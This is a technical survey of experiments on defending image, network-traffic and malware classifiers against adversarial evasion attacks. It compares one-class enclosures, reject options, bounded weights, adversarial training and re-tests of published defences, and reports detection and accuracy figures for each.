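An experiment on photographs shows how much testing with an unadapted attack can overstate security. In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) built one-and-a-half-class detectors for three kinds of editing, using SVMs with 686 features that describe differences between neighbouring pixels. They trained the detectors on 5,000 photographs and their edited versions, then attacked 100 edited test images for each kind of editing. The attack changes an edited photograph's pixels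 until the detector accepts it as an original.

| | Resizing | Median filtering | Contrast enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the two-class SVM: success against that SVM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same attacked images: success against the combination | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack on the combination: success against the combination | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean squared pixel change, attack on the two-class SVM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
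| Mean squared pixel change, attack on the combination | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The attack on the two-class SVM stopped as soon as an image crossed the SVM's boundary. Original photographs lay well beyond that boundary, so the combined classifier could still distinguish the attacked images from them. When the attack targeted the combined classifier itself, every image evaded detection.

The enclosure forced the attacker to change the images more. The distance the attacker had to move, which is the square root of the squared change, rose by 26% to 65%. But even the largest figure in the table corresponds to a typical change of less than one grey level out of 255, which nobody would notice.

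The successful attacks also exposed a weakness in how the parts work together. The one-class model of original photographs rejected 99% of the resized images that got past the combination, but the final classifier accepted them because the two-class SVM's score had moved so far. A stricter rule could reject every image that the one-class model rejects, but it could also flag many genuine photographs, because Barni and colleagues had trained that model with $\nu = 1/8$, which lets it reject up to 12.5% of its training images.

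The loss in performance without an attack is reported as negligible because the area under the whole curve of detection against false positives fell only from 1 for the two-class SVM to 0.99 for the combination. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to this area. A detector could therefore score 0.99 and still detect nothing at those rates, which are where spam and malware filters operate. The tested detectors separated the classes far better than that, but the area alone cannot show that the loss is small at low false positive rates.

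Ordinary image processing affected the classifiers differently. On the resizing task, after JPEG compression at quality 85, the two-class SVM was right 90% of the time, the combination 88%, and the one-class model of original photographs 71%. With a little random noise, the combination was right 93% of the time and the two-class SVM 87%.

### Network traffic

Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, replaced the SVMs with neural networks. They trained a convolutional network on both classes and combined it with two autoencoders, each of which learned to compress and reconstruct examples of one class. An ordinary two-class network made the final decision from the internal values of all three.

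One dataset, N-BaIoT, contains normal traffic from nine internet-connected devices and traffic from the same devices when infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. The combination labelled all the test examples correctly, compared with 99.98% for the convolutional network alone. On a second dataset, RIPE-Atlas, accuracy rose from 99.76% to 100%. The defence therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but these tasks were already very easy without it.

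The paper's abstract reports that the success rate of one attack, I-FGSM, fell from 0.99 to 0. Other attacks launched directly against the combination on N-BaIoT did better:

| Attack | Success against the convolutional network | Success against the combination |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, largest step | 99% | Failed |
| PGD | 98% | Failed |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 30–32% |
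| L-BFGS | 97% | 41% |

I-FGSM and PGD follow the gradient in a series of steps, whereas Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS search for the smallest change that causes an error. A gradient attack can fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction, even when a small change would fool the classifier. The failed attacks in the table are therefore weaker evidence that a classifier is secure than the successful ones are that it is vulnerable.

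Nowroozi and colleagues consider the system secure when an attack succeeds less than half the time. This standard is lenient for a filter because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 41% chance of success, five attempts give a 93% chance of at least one success.

The experiments used standard attacks, many with default settings, and none designed around the structure of the combination. The paper also describes the attacker's knowledge inconsistently, as perfect in one place and as black-box, with no view of the classifier's internals, in another. As in the photograph experiment, attacks made for the two-class part alone fooled the combination less than 1% of the time. The final network is itself a two-class classifier, so its training doesn't guarantee that its decision boundary encloses the normal traffic.

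### Matching the penalty to the attack

Other experiments change the margin but leave the boundary open. Russu compared the standard SVM, whose $\ell_2$ penalty suits dense attacks, with the infinity-norm SVM, which suits sparse ones. Russu tested an ordinary version of each and a version that weighted the two types of error unequally. One task was to tell handwritten 9s, treated as malicious, from 8s, using 500 images of each. The other was to tell spam from legitimate email, using 2,500 messages of each class with 200 words as features. Half of the data was used for testing, so a 1% false positive rate meant two or three errors among the 8s and about 12 among the legitimate emails.

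Russu chose the settings that best balanced detection with and without a simulated attack, both measured at 1% false positives. This allowed some loss of detection on unaltered samples in return for security.

The thesis shows what happened to one image of a 9. A score below zero means that the attack succeeded.

| Classifier | Score after a sparse attack | Score after a dense attack |
|---|---|---|
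| Standard SVM | −0.216 | 0.213 |
| Standard SVM, unequal costs | −0.158 | 0.242 |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 0.112 | −0.163 |
| Infinity-norm SVM, unequal costs | 0.148 | −0.018 |

The sparse attack had an $\ell_1$ budget of 3,000, enough to turn about 12 pixels from black to white. The dense attack had an $\ell_2$ budget of 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over all 784. In each column, whether the image evaded the classifier depended on the penalty, and unequal costs changed the score only slightly. The curves for the whole test set showed the same pattern. On spam, where Russu tested only sparse attacks, the infinity-norm SVM was again much more secure than the standard one.

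Russu explains that unequal costs add little because it is hard to gain security while keeping false positives at 1%. Unequal costs shift the boundary, but resetting the threshold undoes that shift.

Kernel SVMs gained more from unequal costs, because the costs can change the shape of a curved boundary as well as its position. Russu tested this on PDF files containing JavaScript, using 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, again at 1% false positives. All the classifiers used the Laplacian kernel, and attackers could only add function calls. Unequal costs significantly improved detection under attack, more than giving each class its own $\gamma$ did. Choosing these settings required simulating attacks during training, which Russu describes as computationally demanding. The experiment had no RBF kernel for comparison, so it does not test the advice to prefer the Laplacian kernel against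 sparse attacks.

A further experiment in the thesis compared penalties for linear filters that must run on limited hardware. It used 100 features and 500 files or emails of each class, and averaged detection over false positive rates up to 10%, a much looser standard. The infinity-norm SVM was the most secure on both PDF files and spam. The octagonal penalty, which also pushes weights to zero, came reasonably close. On PDF files it set 69% of the weights to zero, so the filter needs much less computation. On spam it set only 12% to zero, partly because Russu chose settings for that task that put more emphasis on security.

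The PDF result also shows that the evenness of a classifier's weights is a limited measure of its security. Russu divided the average absolute weight by the largest one, so equal weights give 100%. The octagonal filter scored 29% and the standard SVM 47%, yet the octagonal filter was harder to evade. Attackers could only add function calls, so large positive weights did not help them.

### Bounded weights in an Android malware detector

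*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) reports Android experiments that used far more data. The starting point was Drebin, a detector that can run on the phone. It looks for features such as permissions, function calls and web addresses in an app's files and scores them with a linear SVM. The secure version keeps the usual $\ell_2$ penalty but also limits the size of each weight, which spreads the weight over more features, much as an infinity-norm penalty does.

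The data comprised 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each of ten runs used 30,000 apps to train the detectors, another 30,000 for attackers to train substitute detectors, and the rest for testing. The detectors used 10,000 of more than a million features. A third detector used an older method of evening out the weights, averaging 50 linear SVMs that were each trained on a random part of the data and features.

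Without an attack, the averaged detector had the best detection rate, above 96% at 1% false positives. The standard SVM and the secure version were slightly worse. An attacker who knew the standard SVM completely could cut its detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. The same drop took 15 changes against the secure version. That is 7.5 times as many, which Demontis and colleagues round up to "about ten times".

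The weights account for most of the difference. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the averaged detector and 0.5 in the secure version. To lower a score by 5, an attacker would need at least two changes against the first, five against the second and ten against the third.

The loss in ordinary detection stayed small partly because of how Demontis and colleagues chose the limits on the weights. To avoid reducing ordinary detection unnecessarily, they maximised detection without an attack plus 0.01 times the average detection under attack. A larger factor could have led to a different balance between the two.

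Another detector in the experiments used only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Attackers can add to the manifest but can hardly remove anything without breaking the app. This detector did significantly worse than the others on unaltered malware because it used no information from the program code. Relying on features that are hard to manipulate can therefore weaken detection if those features carry too little information.

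Evasion without knowledge of the detector was much less effective. Demontis and colleagues disguised about 1,500 malicious apps in seven ways with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects app code from inspection. At a 1% false positive rate, every detector still caught at least 90% of the apps under each disguise.

A mimicry attack, which made malicious apps resemble harmless ones without using the detector's weights, needed more changes than an attack with full knowledge. After many changes, however, the malicious apps had almost the same distribution of features as harmless ones, which made them nearly indistinguishable. Limiting the weights increases the number of changes an attacker needs to reach that point but cannot prevent the attacker from reaching it. Demontis and colleagues attribute this remaining weakness to the features.

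### Adversarial training in recent detectors

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares it with three other protections for Windows malware detectors, including the removal of vulnerable features. All four protections are given the same 1,033 altered files, so none has the advantage of more attack examples. The comparison measures accuracy by the area under the whole curve. As with the photograph detectors, this measure gives little information about performance at false positive rates below 1%.

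*RoMA* (2025) cites earlier findings that adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered samples, but its own training method gave higher accuracy than the methods it was compared with, both with and without an attack. Its task is malware attribution, or working out where a known piece of malware came from. This task has no harmless class, so the result does not show whether a detector could make the same gain without more false positives.

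*REPLICANT* (2026) trained Android malware detectors on altered malware from two kinds of attack. One optimises the changes to each file separately. The other learns a general strategy for altering files and produces more varied samples in the process. Training on either kind lowered the detectors' F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month of testing. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so the drop could come from missed malware, false positives or both.

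These detectors therefore still performed slightly worse on unaltered samples at first, as in the older experiments. In later months, as malware changed, training on the varied samples from the learned attack slightly improved most detectors' performance on unaltered apps and gave better protection against attacks they had not been trained on. The earlier spam, PDF and Android experiments could not have revealed this delayed benefit because they drew their training and test data at random from the same collections.

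## Experiments on image classifiers that reject unfamiliar inputs

Designers of object-recognition classifiers enclose every class in a boundary, because there is no single harmless class to enclose as there is in spam and malware filtering. The classifier rejects any image that falls outside all the boundaries, including some unmanipulated images.

### The iCub robot

iCub learns to recognise objects from a human teacher, who shows it each object and says what it is. The robot crops the object out of its camera image and feeds the crop, 128 pixels square, to a deep network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the network's last layers turns the image into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier names the object from those. Retraining the whole network would take too much computing power for the robot, so when the teacher corrects a mistake,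 only the small classifier changes. Melis and colleagues wanted a defence that fits this design, so theirs changes only the classifier.

The researchers compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and an RBF SVM with a reject option, which rejects an image unless its highest class score is above zero. After a rejection, the iCub robot can ask its teacher, so a false rejection leads to an unnecessary question. The dataset has 28 classes, made up of seven kinds of object, such as cups and plates, with four different items of each kind. Telling one cup from another is hard for iCub even without an attack, so the researchers also used a smaller set with one item of each kind. They kept 100 images per class, which gave 2,800 images in the full set and 700 in the smaller one.

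The attacks altered images within an $\ell_2$ budget, using the gradient of the class scores backpropagated through the network to the pixels. As the budget grew, the linear SVM and the plain RBF SVM lost accuracy at about the same rate, so the RBF kernel gave no benefit without a reject option. With the option, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests, and at small budgets it even rose. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images immediately become blind-spot samples, which the classifier rejects. At larger budgets, the images move into another class's region and the classifier accepts them.

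The researchers then made the reject option stricter, raising the false negative rate of each object's SVM by 5% on a validation set. If this means percentage points, five more in every hundred images of a cup score too low for the cup's SVM, and the robot rejects them unless another object's SVM accepts them. The change made the classifier significantly more secure on the seven-object task but caused more errors on unmanipulated images. Melis and colleagues show these accuracies only in a plot, so the direction of the trade-off is clearer than its size.

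### Small changes in pixels, large changes in features

The reject option uses distances between feature vectors, whereas the attacker's budget limits how much the pixels can change, so the protection depends on how far a change in the pixels moves the features. To measure this, Melis and colleagues altered each training image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, once in a random direction and once in the direction of an attack. The random change moved the features by 0.022 on average and the attack by 2.386, about 108 times as far. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, spreading a distance of 10 evenly over all 49,152 values in an image changes each by less than a twentieth of a grey level.

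The RBF score in the robot's classifier can still fall only so fast per unit of feature distance, but the network amplifies the attacker's changes before they reach the SVM. With a small change to the image, an attacker can therefore cross the empty space between two classes and land among the training samples of another class. The attack is then an indistinguishable sample, and no boundary drawn in the same features can exclude it.

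Image attacks also lack the restriction that made enclosure so effective in the two-dimensional example, where the attacker could not change $x_1$. An attacker with access to the whole image can change any pixel. Melis and colleagues still evaded the classifier when they altered only the label of a detergent bottle, as a sticker would, although the change was easier to see. They edited stored images and did not make a physical sticker.

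They conclude that a new final classifier can reduce the weakness but not remove it. Removing it would require training the network itself so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in its features.

### Deep Neural Rejection

A defence can also examine the features at several layers of the network. An altered picture of a frog may have the features of an ordinary ship in the last layer but resemble neither a frog nor a ship in an earlier one. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) built such a defence in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* and compared it with the single-layer defence from the iCub study.

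Deep Neural Rejection uses the outputs of three layers of a trained network. These are the last three layers for handwritten digits (MNIST), and the last layer and two earlier ones for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. An RBF SVM on each layer gives a score to each of the ten classes. A fourth RBF SVM, the combiner, takes all 30 scores and produces a final score $s_k$ for each class $k$. The classifier outputs the class with the highest final score if that score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and rejects the image otherwise.

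In the frog example, the last layer's SVM might give a high score to "ship" while the other two SVMs give low scores to every class. Few training images produce such a combination. The combiner's scores decrease with distance from the combinations in its training data, so all ten scores stay low and the classifier rejects the image.

SVMs tend to give clearer scores to their own training images than to new ones, so a combiner trained on those scores would be fitted to clearer scores than new images produce. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore split the training data into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two and scored the third, and repeated this until every part had scores. They then trained the combiner on these scores. Each of five runs used 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images, separate from the images used to train the network.

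The researchers chose $\theta$ so that the classifier rejected 10% of unmanipulated images, a high rate compared with the 1% or less used in tests of malware detectors. Without an attack, the undefended network was slightly more accurate than either defence, because both defences rejected images they should have accepted. Under attack, both defences did better than the undefended network, and Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than the single-layer version.

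At some budgets, the single-layer defence rejected more of the attacked images but had lower accuracy because it mislabelled more of those it accepted. Sotgiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier layers give their defence tighter boundaries around the classes.

They also plot accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate as $\theta$ changes, with one curve for each of several perturbation budgets. Raising $\theta$ makes the classifier reject more attacks but also more unmanipulated images.

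### How refusals affect the score

The accuracies in these experiments depend on the usual scoring rule for classifiers with a reject option. A rejection counts as an error when there is no attack and as a success when there is one, however small the change to the input.

Suppose a classifier labels 86 of 100 unmanipulated images correctly, mislabels 4 and refuses 10. Its accuracy is 86%, because refusing an unmanipulated image counts as an error. If an attacker now changes every image by an amount too small to affect any decision, accuracy rises to 96%, because refusing a manipulated image counts as a success. A classifier that refused everything would score 0% without an attack and 100% under any attack.

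If Melis and colleagues used the same rule, some of the rise they saw at small budgets comes from the scoring alone. Unlike the stratified loss of Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, the rule also doesn't penalize a classifier for rejecting slightly altered images that it could have classified correctly. Comparing two classifiers with a reject option is therefore fair only if their false rejection rates match. Sotgiu and colleagues matched them at 10%.

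### A faster version

Deep Neural Rejection is slow because its four SVMs compare each CIFAR-10 image with 25,555 stored reference points. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the SVMs with small RBF networks, which adjust their reference points during training instead of taking them from the training images. This reduced the number of points to 900. In the single-layer defence, the number fell from 5,257 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and from 736 to 10 on MNIST.

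With thresholds again set to refuse 10% of unmanipulated images, the faster versions were about as accurate under attack as the originals. On unmanipulated CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of the three-layer defence fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. Refusals cannot have been counted as errors in these figures, because a classifier that refuses 10% of its inputs can classify at most 90% of them correctly.

### The re-test of Deep Neural Rejection

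Sotgiu and colleagues designed their attack with knowledge of the defence. They also gave a way to check whether such an attack works. Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is large enough, because an attacker without a limit could replace the image with a genuine image of another class. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has probably failed to find a solution that exists.

Crecchi and colleagues' attacks on Deep Neural Rejection often got stuck in regions where the classifier rejects every input, because RBF scores are almost flat there. The fading scores that make enclosure possible can therefore also keep a gradient attack from finding a classifier's weaknesses.

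Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested the defence again in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on the original work. They first repeated the original kind of attack on 100 images, with a budget of 0.031, the usual value for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. The defence had a robust accuracy of 75% against this attack, but only 2% or 3% against better-optimised ones.

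The first attack had not converged, since it was still making progress on all 100 images when it stopped. It also failed on all ten images that the researchers attacked with no limit on the budget, even though success is always possible in that setting.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, improved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2–3% |
| A detector based on how decisions change near an input | 77% | 1–3% |
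| Adversarially trained network without a reject option | 48% | No fault found in the attack |

Sampling error on 100 images is at most about ten percentage points, far too little to explain the first two falls. The re-test covers only one budget, so Deep Neural Rejection may still stop smaller changes. But a designer using it with the original threshold would reject a tenth of unmanipulated images and could expect almost no protection at this budget.

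The result also depended on which loss the attack optimised. One version of a widely used automatic attack, without manual adaptation, reduced the robust accuracy of Deep Neural Rejection to 2% and that of the other detector to 3%. Another version, with a different loss, reduced them only to 20% and 68%. Pintor and colleagues add that an attack may fall short even when it passes all their checks, so robust accuracy measured this way remains an upper estimate.

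Detectors had failed re-tests before. Pintor and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. They also cite a later review of 13 defences, all published after researchers had issued guidelines for testing. The review found that all 13 were less robust than first reported.

Researchers tested many early detectors only against attacks made for other classifiers. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) noticed that attacks tend to push samples of each class towards a few other classes. For each of ten classes, they trained one network on the classes that attacks most often confuse with it and another on the remaining classes. Adding a general network trained on all ten classes gave an ensemble of 21 networks, with eleven trained on any given class. Unless all eleven networks for some class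 vote for it, the ensemble averages all 21 outputs, which lowers its confidence.

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the specialist ensemble let through far fewer attacks than an ensemble of five ordinary networks. At a higher threshold, it rejected most attacks but also more unmanipulated images. Abbasi and Gagné made their attacks against a separate network, so the experiment does not show what happens when an attacker tries to make the specialists agree.

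### A reject option on an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training makes the network itself more resistant to small changes in the input, as Melis and colleagues had recommended. It doesn't prevent every error, so several groups have added a reject option to catch some of the rest.

The simplest method rejects an image when the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, is low. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, compare this with the true confidence, the probability assigned to the correct class. If the confidence exceeds 1/2, the prediction is correct exactly when the true confidence also exceeds 1/2. This is because the two are equal for a correct prediction, while for a wrong one the correct class gets at most the remaining probability, which is less than 1/2.

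Nobody knows the correct class when the network is in use. Pang and colleagues therefore train a second output, $A(x)$, to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. Multiplying the confidence by $A(x)$ gives the rectified confidence. They prove that if $A(x)$ is off by at most $\xi/2$ and the confidence exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2-\xi}$$

then the rectified confidence is above 1/2 for right answers and below 1/2 for wrong ones. Take a confidence of 0.8 and an error in $A(x)$ of at most 0.25, so that $\xi = 0.5$ and the condition requires a confidence above 0.67. If the answer is right, the true ratio is 1, $A(x)$ is at least 0.75 and the rectified confidence is at least 0.6. If the answer is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.2. The true ratio is then at most 0.25, $A(x)$ is at most 0.5 and the rectified confidence is at most 0.4.

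With the theorem, the hard part becomes learning $A(x)$, and nobody can check its error on a given image. In one experiment, only about half of the attacked images met the conditions. The main tests use the rectified confidence alone, with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images.

This measure differs from the false rejection rate because it leaves out images that the network would have mislabelled. One adversarially trained network correctly labelled 82.7% of unmanipulated CIFAR-10 images. With a plain confidence threshold, it correctly labelled about 87.4% of those it accepted. If it rejected the full 5% of the images it would have labelled correctly, it must have rejected about 10% of all images. Roughly six of every ten rejections would then have prevented an error, making them much less harmful than rejections of images the network would have labelled correctly.

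Rectified confidence improved accuracy under attack only slightly. With changes of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled about 57.3% of the images it accepted when it used a plain confidence threshold, and about 58.2% when it used rectified confidence. In a similar test, applying the same threshold to the true confidence would have raised this figure to about 89%, so the learned estimate achieves very little of the possible gain.

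Those attacks targeted only the classifier. Pang and colleagues also designed five adaptive attacks against the classifier and the reject option together, and they report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In another experiment, fooling both took changes about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. But the attacker's image had to exceed the median rectified confidence of the training images, a threshold that would reject about half of those training images.

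An attack that is not adapted to the reject option can give misleading results. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, the network with rectified confidence correctly classified 84% of the images it accepted. But AutoAttack does not account for the reject option, and it returns the original image whenever it fails to cause an error, so many of the accepted images were probably unaltered.

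### Refusing images near the boundary

Chen and colleagues implemented the construction from their theorem, which rejects every input in a band around the decision boundary. Their defence runs a small attack on each test image, within what they call the consistency radius. If the attack changes the label, the image lies close to the boundary and the classifier rejects it. This takes 10 to 20 extra steps per image. The defence works with any base network, and they used adversarially trained ones.

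They set the radius so that the classifier refused about 5% of correctly classified, unmanipulated images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1% on MNIST. They chose thresholds for the other defences that gave the same refusal rates. They then ran several adaptive attacks on each defence and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. Some attacks sought a wrong label that the classifier would accept, and others tried to make it refuse a barely changed image.

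The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 when refusing an altered image carries no penalty. Errors and refusals on unaltered images also count as failures. The networks were trained against changes of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Failures, changes up to 8/255 | Failures, changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 84.9% |
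| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 51.2% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, consistency check | 42.9% | 78.1% |

Under these stronger attacks, the rectified confidence of Pang and colleagues had no advantage over a plain threshold, since the difference of 1.2 points is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images. The consistency check beat both by about seven points. Most of the robustness in the table still comes from how the base network was trained. Tramèr's reduction implies that if a detector succeeds on 57% of images at 8/255, there is a classifier that does so at 4/255. This is believable for CIFAR-10, where the best classifiers at the time reached about 67% at 8/255.

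The results on MNIST were very different. At the training budget of 0.3, the consistency check reduced failures from 8.4% to 3.9%. At 0.4, adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on every image, whereas the consistency check failed on 9.6%.

The width of the band helps to explain the contrast. On MNIST, refusing 1% of correctly classified images allowed a radius of 0.1. If training places most digits at least 0.3 from the boundary, an attacker has to move one of them by more than 0.4 to get a wrong label accepted. On CIFAR-10, refusing 5% allowed a radius of only 0.0055, or 1.4/255, which extends the protection from about 8/255 to 9.4/255, far short of 16/255. A wider band would have refused too many photographs because so many lie close to the boundary.

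The band has another drawback on MNIST, where the base network can correctly classify most slightly altered digits. Chen and colleagues applied a ramp loss with $t = 2$, which penalises rejecting an altered image unless the change uses the whole budget. At a budget of 0.3, the consistency check had a loss of 0.133, compared with 0.097 for the same network with a confidence threshold.

Chen and colleagues also attacked CCAT, the detector that rejected tiny changes to almost every digit. Pintor and colleagues had measured its robust accuracy at 90% for changes of up to 8/255, but they also found signs that their attacks were failing. Under the attacks of Chen and colleagues, it scored 28% on CIFAR-10. This figure also counts errors and rejections on unmanipulated images as failures, but that probably does not explain most of the gap.

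### Two detectors from 2026

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmanipulated images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pang and colleagues, the same type of network classified 95.4% of such images correctly after ordinary training and 82.7% after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore loses more correct answers than the reject option refuses.

*Learning to Verify* avoids it by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained on attacks designed to fool both networks at once, a form of adversarial training applied only to the verifier. The classifier predicts a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The classifier keeps its accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10, while the verifier alone reaches 86%.

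The researchers set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to refuse 5% of unmanipulated images. They then attacked each detector with knowledge of its score and counted how often a successful attack on the classifier also got past the detector:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanipulated images that the verifier system refuses | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
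| $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to 8/255 that pass the verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks up to 3.0 that pass the verifier | 96% | 95% | 38% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks that pass a feature-distance detector | 100% | 97% | 99.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks that pass a confidence threshold | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |

Like the iCub defence, the feature-distance detector rejects images whose features lie far from those of the predicted class. It stopped almost no attacks, as the distances measured on iCub would suggest for a network without adversarial training. The verifier did better because its training included attacks. When the researchers left them out of training on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that passed rose from 54% to 99.8%.

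Each attack had to reach a class chosen in advance, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label would probably succeed more often. The results for $\ell_2$ attacks also depend on image size. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the verifier was trained on. If the researchers kept STL-10 at its original 96 by 96 pixels, the same change has a length of 5.2, and a budget of 3.0 is smaller than the changes used in training. This may explain why the verifier did so much better on STL-10.

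*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images together, as Rejectron does, for differences from a reference set of unmanipulated images. The detector compares how widely the features of the two sets spread and how strongly they react to random noise. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. This limits false alarms to 5% of unmanipulated batches. A false alarm flags every image in the batch, so on average 5% of unmanipulated images are still flagged.

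The CIFAR-10 tests used batches made up entirely of attack images, with changes of up to 4/255. The detector flagged every batch of ten when the attack was not designed to evade it. An adaptive attack reduced this to 82%, but the detector still flagged 99.8% of batches of 20. With the measure of spread alone, detection fell from 100% to 19% on batches of ten.

Attackers can also hide their images among those of other users. In batches of 50 images, the detector raised an alarm only 35% of the time when ten were attacks not designed to evade it, and 90% of the time when 20 were. An alarm does not identify the attacked images, so the operator has to inspect the whole batch or pass it to another defence. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the test responds to any difference from the reference set, including harmless changes in the images people send.

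## Experiments on adversarial training: margin size and clean accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 tests of reject options, adversarial training accounted for most of the robustness and most of the loss in clean accuracy. It gives a deep network a noise-specific margin, whose size depends mainly on the perturbation budget used in training and, in TRADES, on the weight given to robustness.

### Training on attacked images

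*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats adversarial training as a min–max problem. For a network with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $L$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $S$ contains every change within the budget $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is an attack on a training image, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it.

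For each batch of images, a gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches within the budget for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The training program then adjusts the network to give the altered images their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth losses because, if the attack finds the single worst change, the gradient of the loss there is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD may miss the worst change, but the method still trained networks reliably in the paper's experiments.

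If adversarial training succeeds completely on an image, every version of it within $\varepsilon$ gets the right label, so the decision boundary lies at least $\varepsilon$ away in the chosen norm. For a linear classifier, adversarial training amounts to the dual-norm penalty, but a deep network can bend its boundary around each training image separately.

A larger perturbation budget requires a wider margin. *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lists results for a small network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with two $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The network labelled 84.9% of unmanipulated images correctly with a budget of 8/255 and 79.3% with 12/255, so raising the budget by four grey levels lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

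TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a second control, a weight $\beta$ on the term of its loss that pushes the boundary away from the data. This weight is often 6. Suppose a network could learn either of two boundaries for 1,000 images:

| | Boundary A | Boundary B |
|---|---|---|
| Images mislabelled without an attack | 50 | 120 |
| Correctly labelled images within the budget of the boundary | 400 | 300 |
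| Clean accuracy | 95% | 88% |
| Robust accuracy | 55% | 58% |
| Weighted total, $\beta = 0.5$ | 250 | 270 |
| Weighted total, $\beta = 6$ | 2,450 | 1,920 |

The smaller weight favours A and the larger one favours B. With a weight of 6, training would allow up to six extra clean errors to protect one other image from the attacker. Real training uses smooth losses instead of counts, so this ratio is only approximate.

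### The cost on image benchmarks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It tests each model with AutoAttack, because weaker attacks can badly overstate robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports one network with a robust accuracy of 65% under 20 steps of PGD but 41% under AutoAttack.

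These ranking entries are all for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. The numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and relative width.

| Training | Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| TRADES | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training, no extra images | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
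| Adversarial training, extra photographs | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Adversarial training, 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the architecture used for the TRADES network reached 95.8% accuracy on unmanipulated images after normal training. TRADES therefore raised the error rate on these images from 4.2% to 15.1%, an increase to more than three and a half times the original rate.

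The 2024 model in the last row leads the RobustBench list. A method called MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but an attack adapted to its extra processing step reduced its score to 73.1%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from the ranking with normally trained ones. The last column of the table below covers the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published result from normal training on exactly the same type of network.

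| Dataset and budget | Best normally trained model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost on the same type of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
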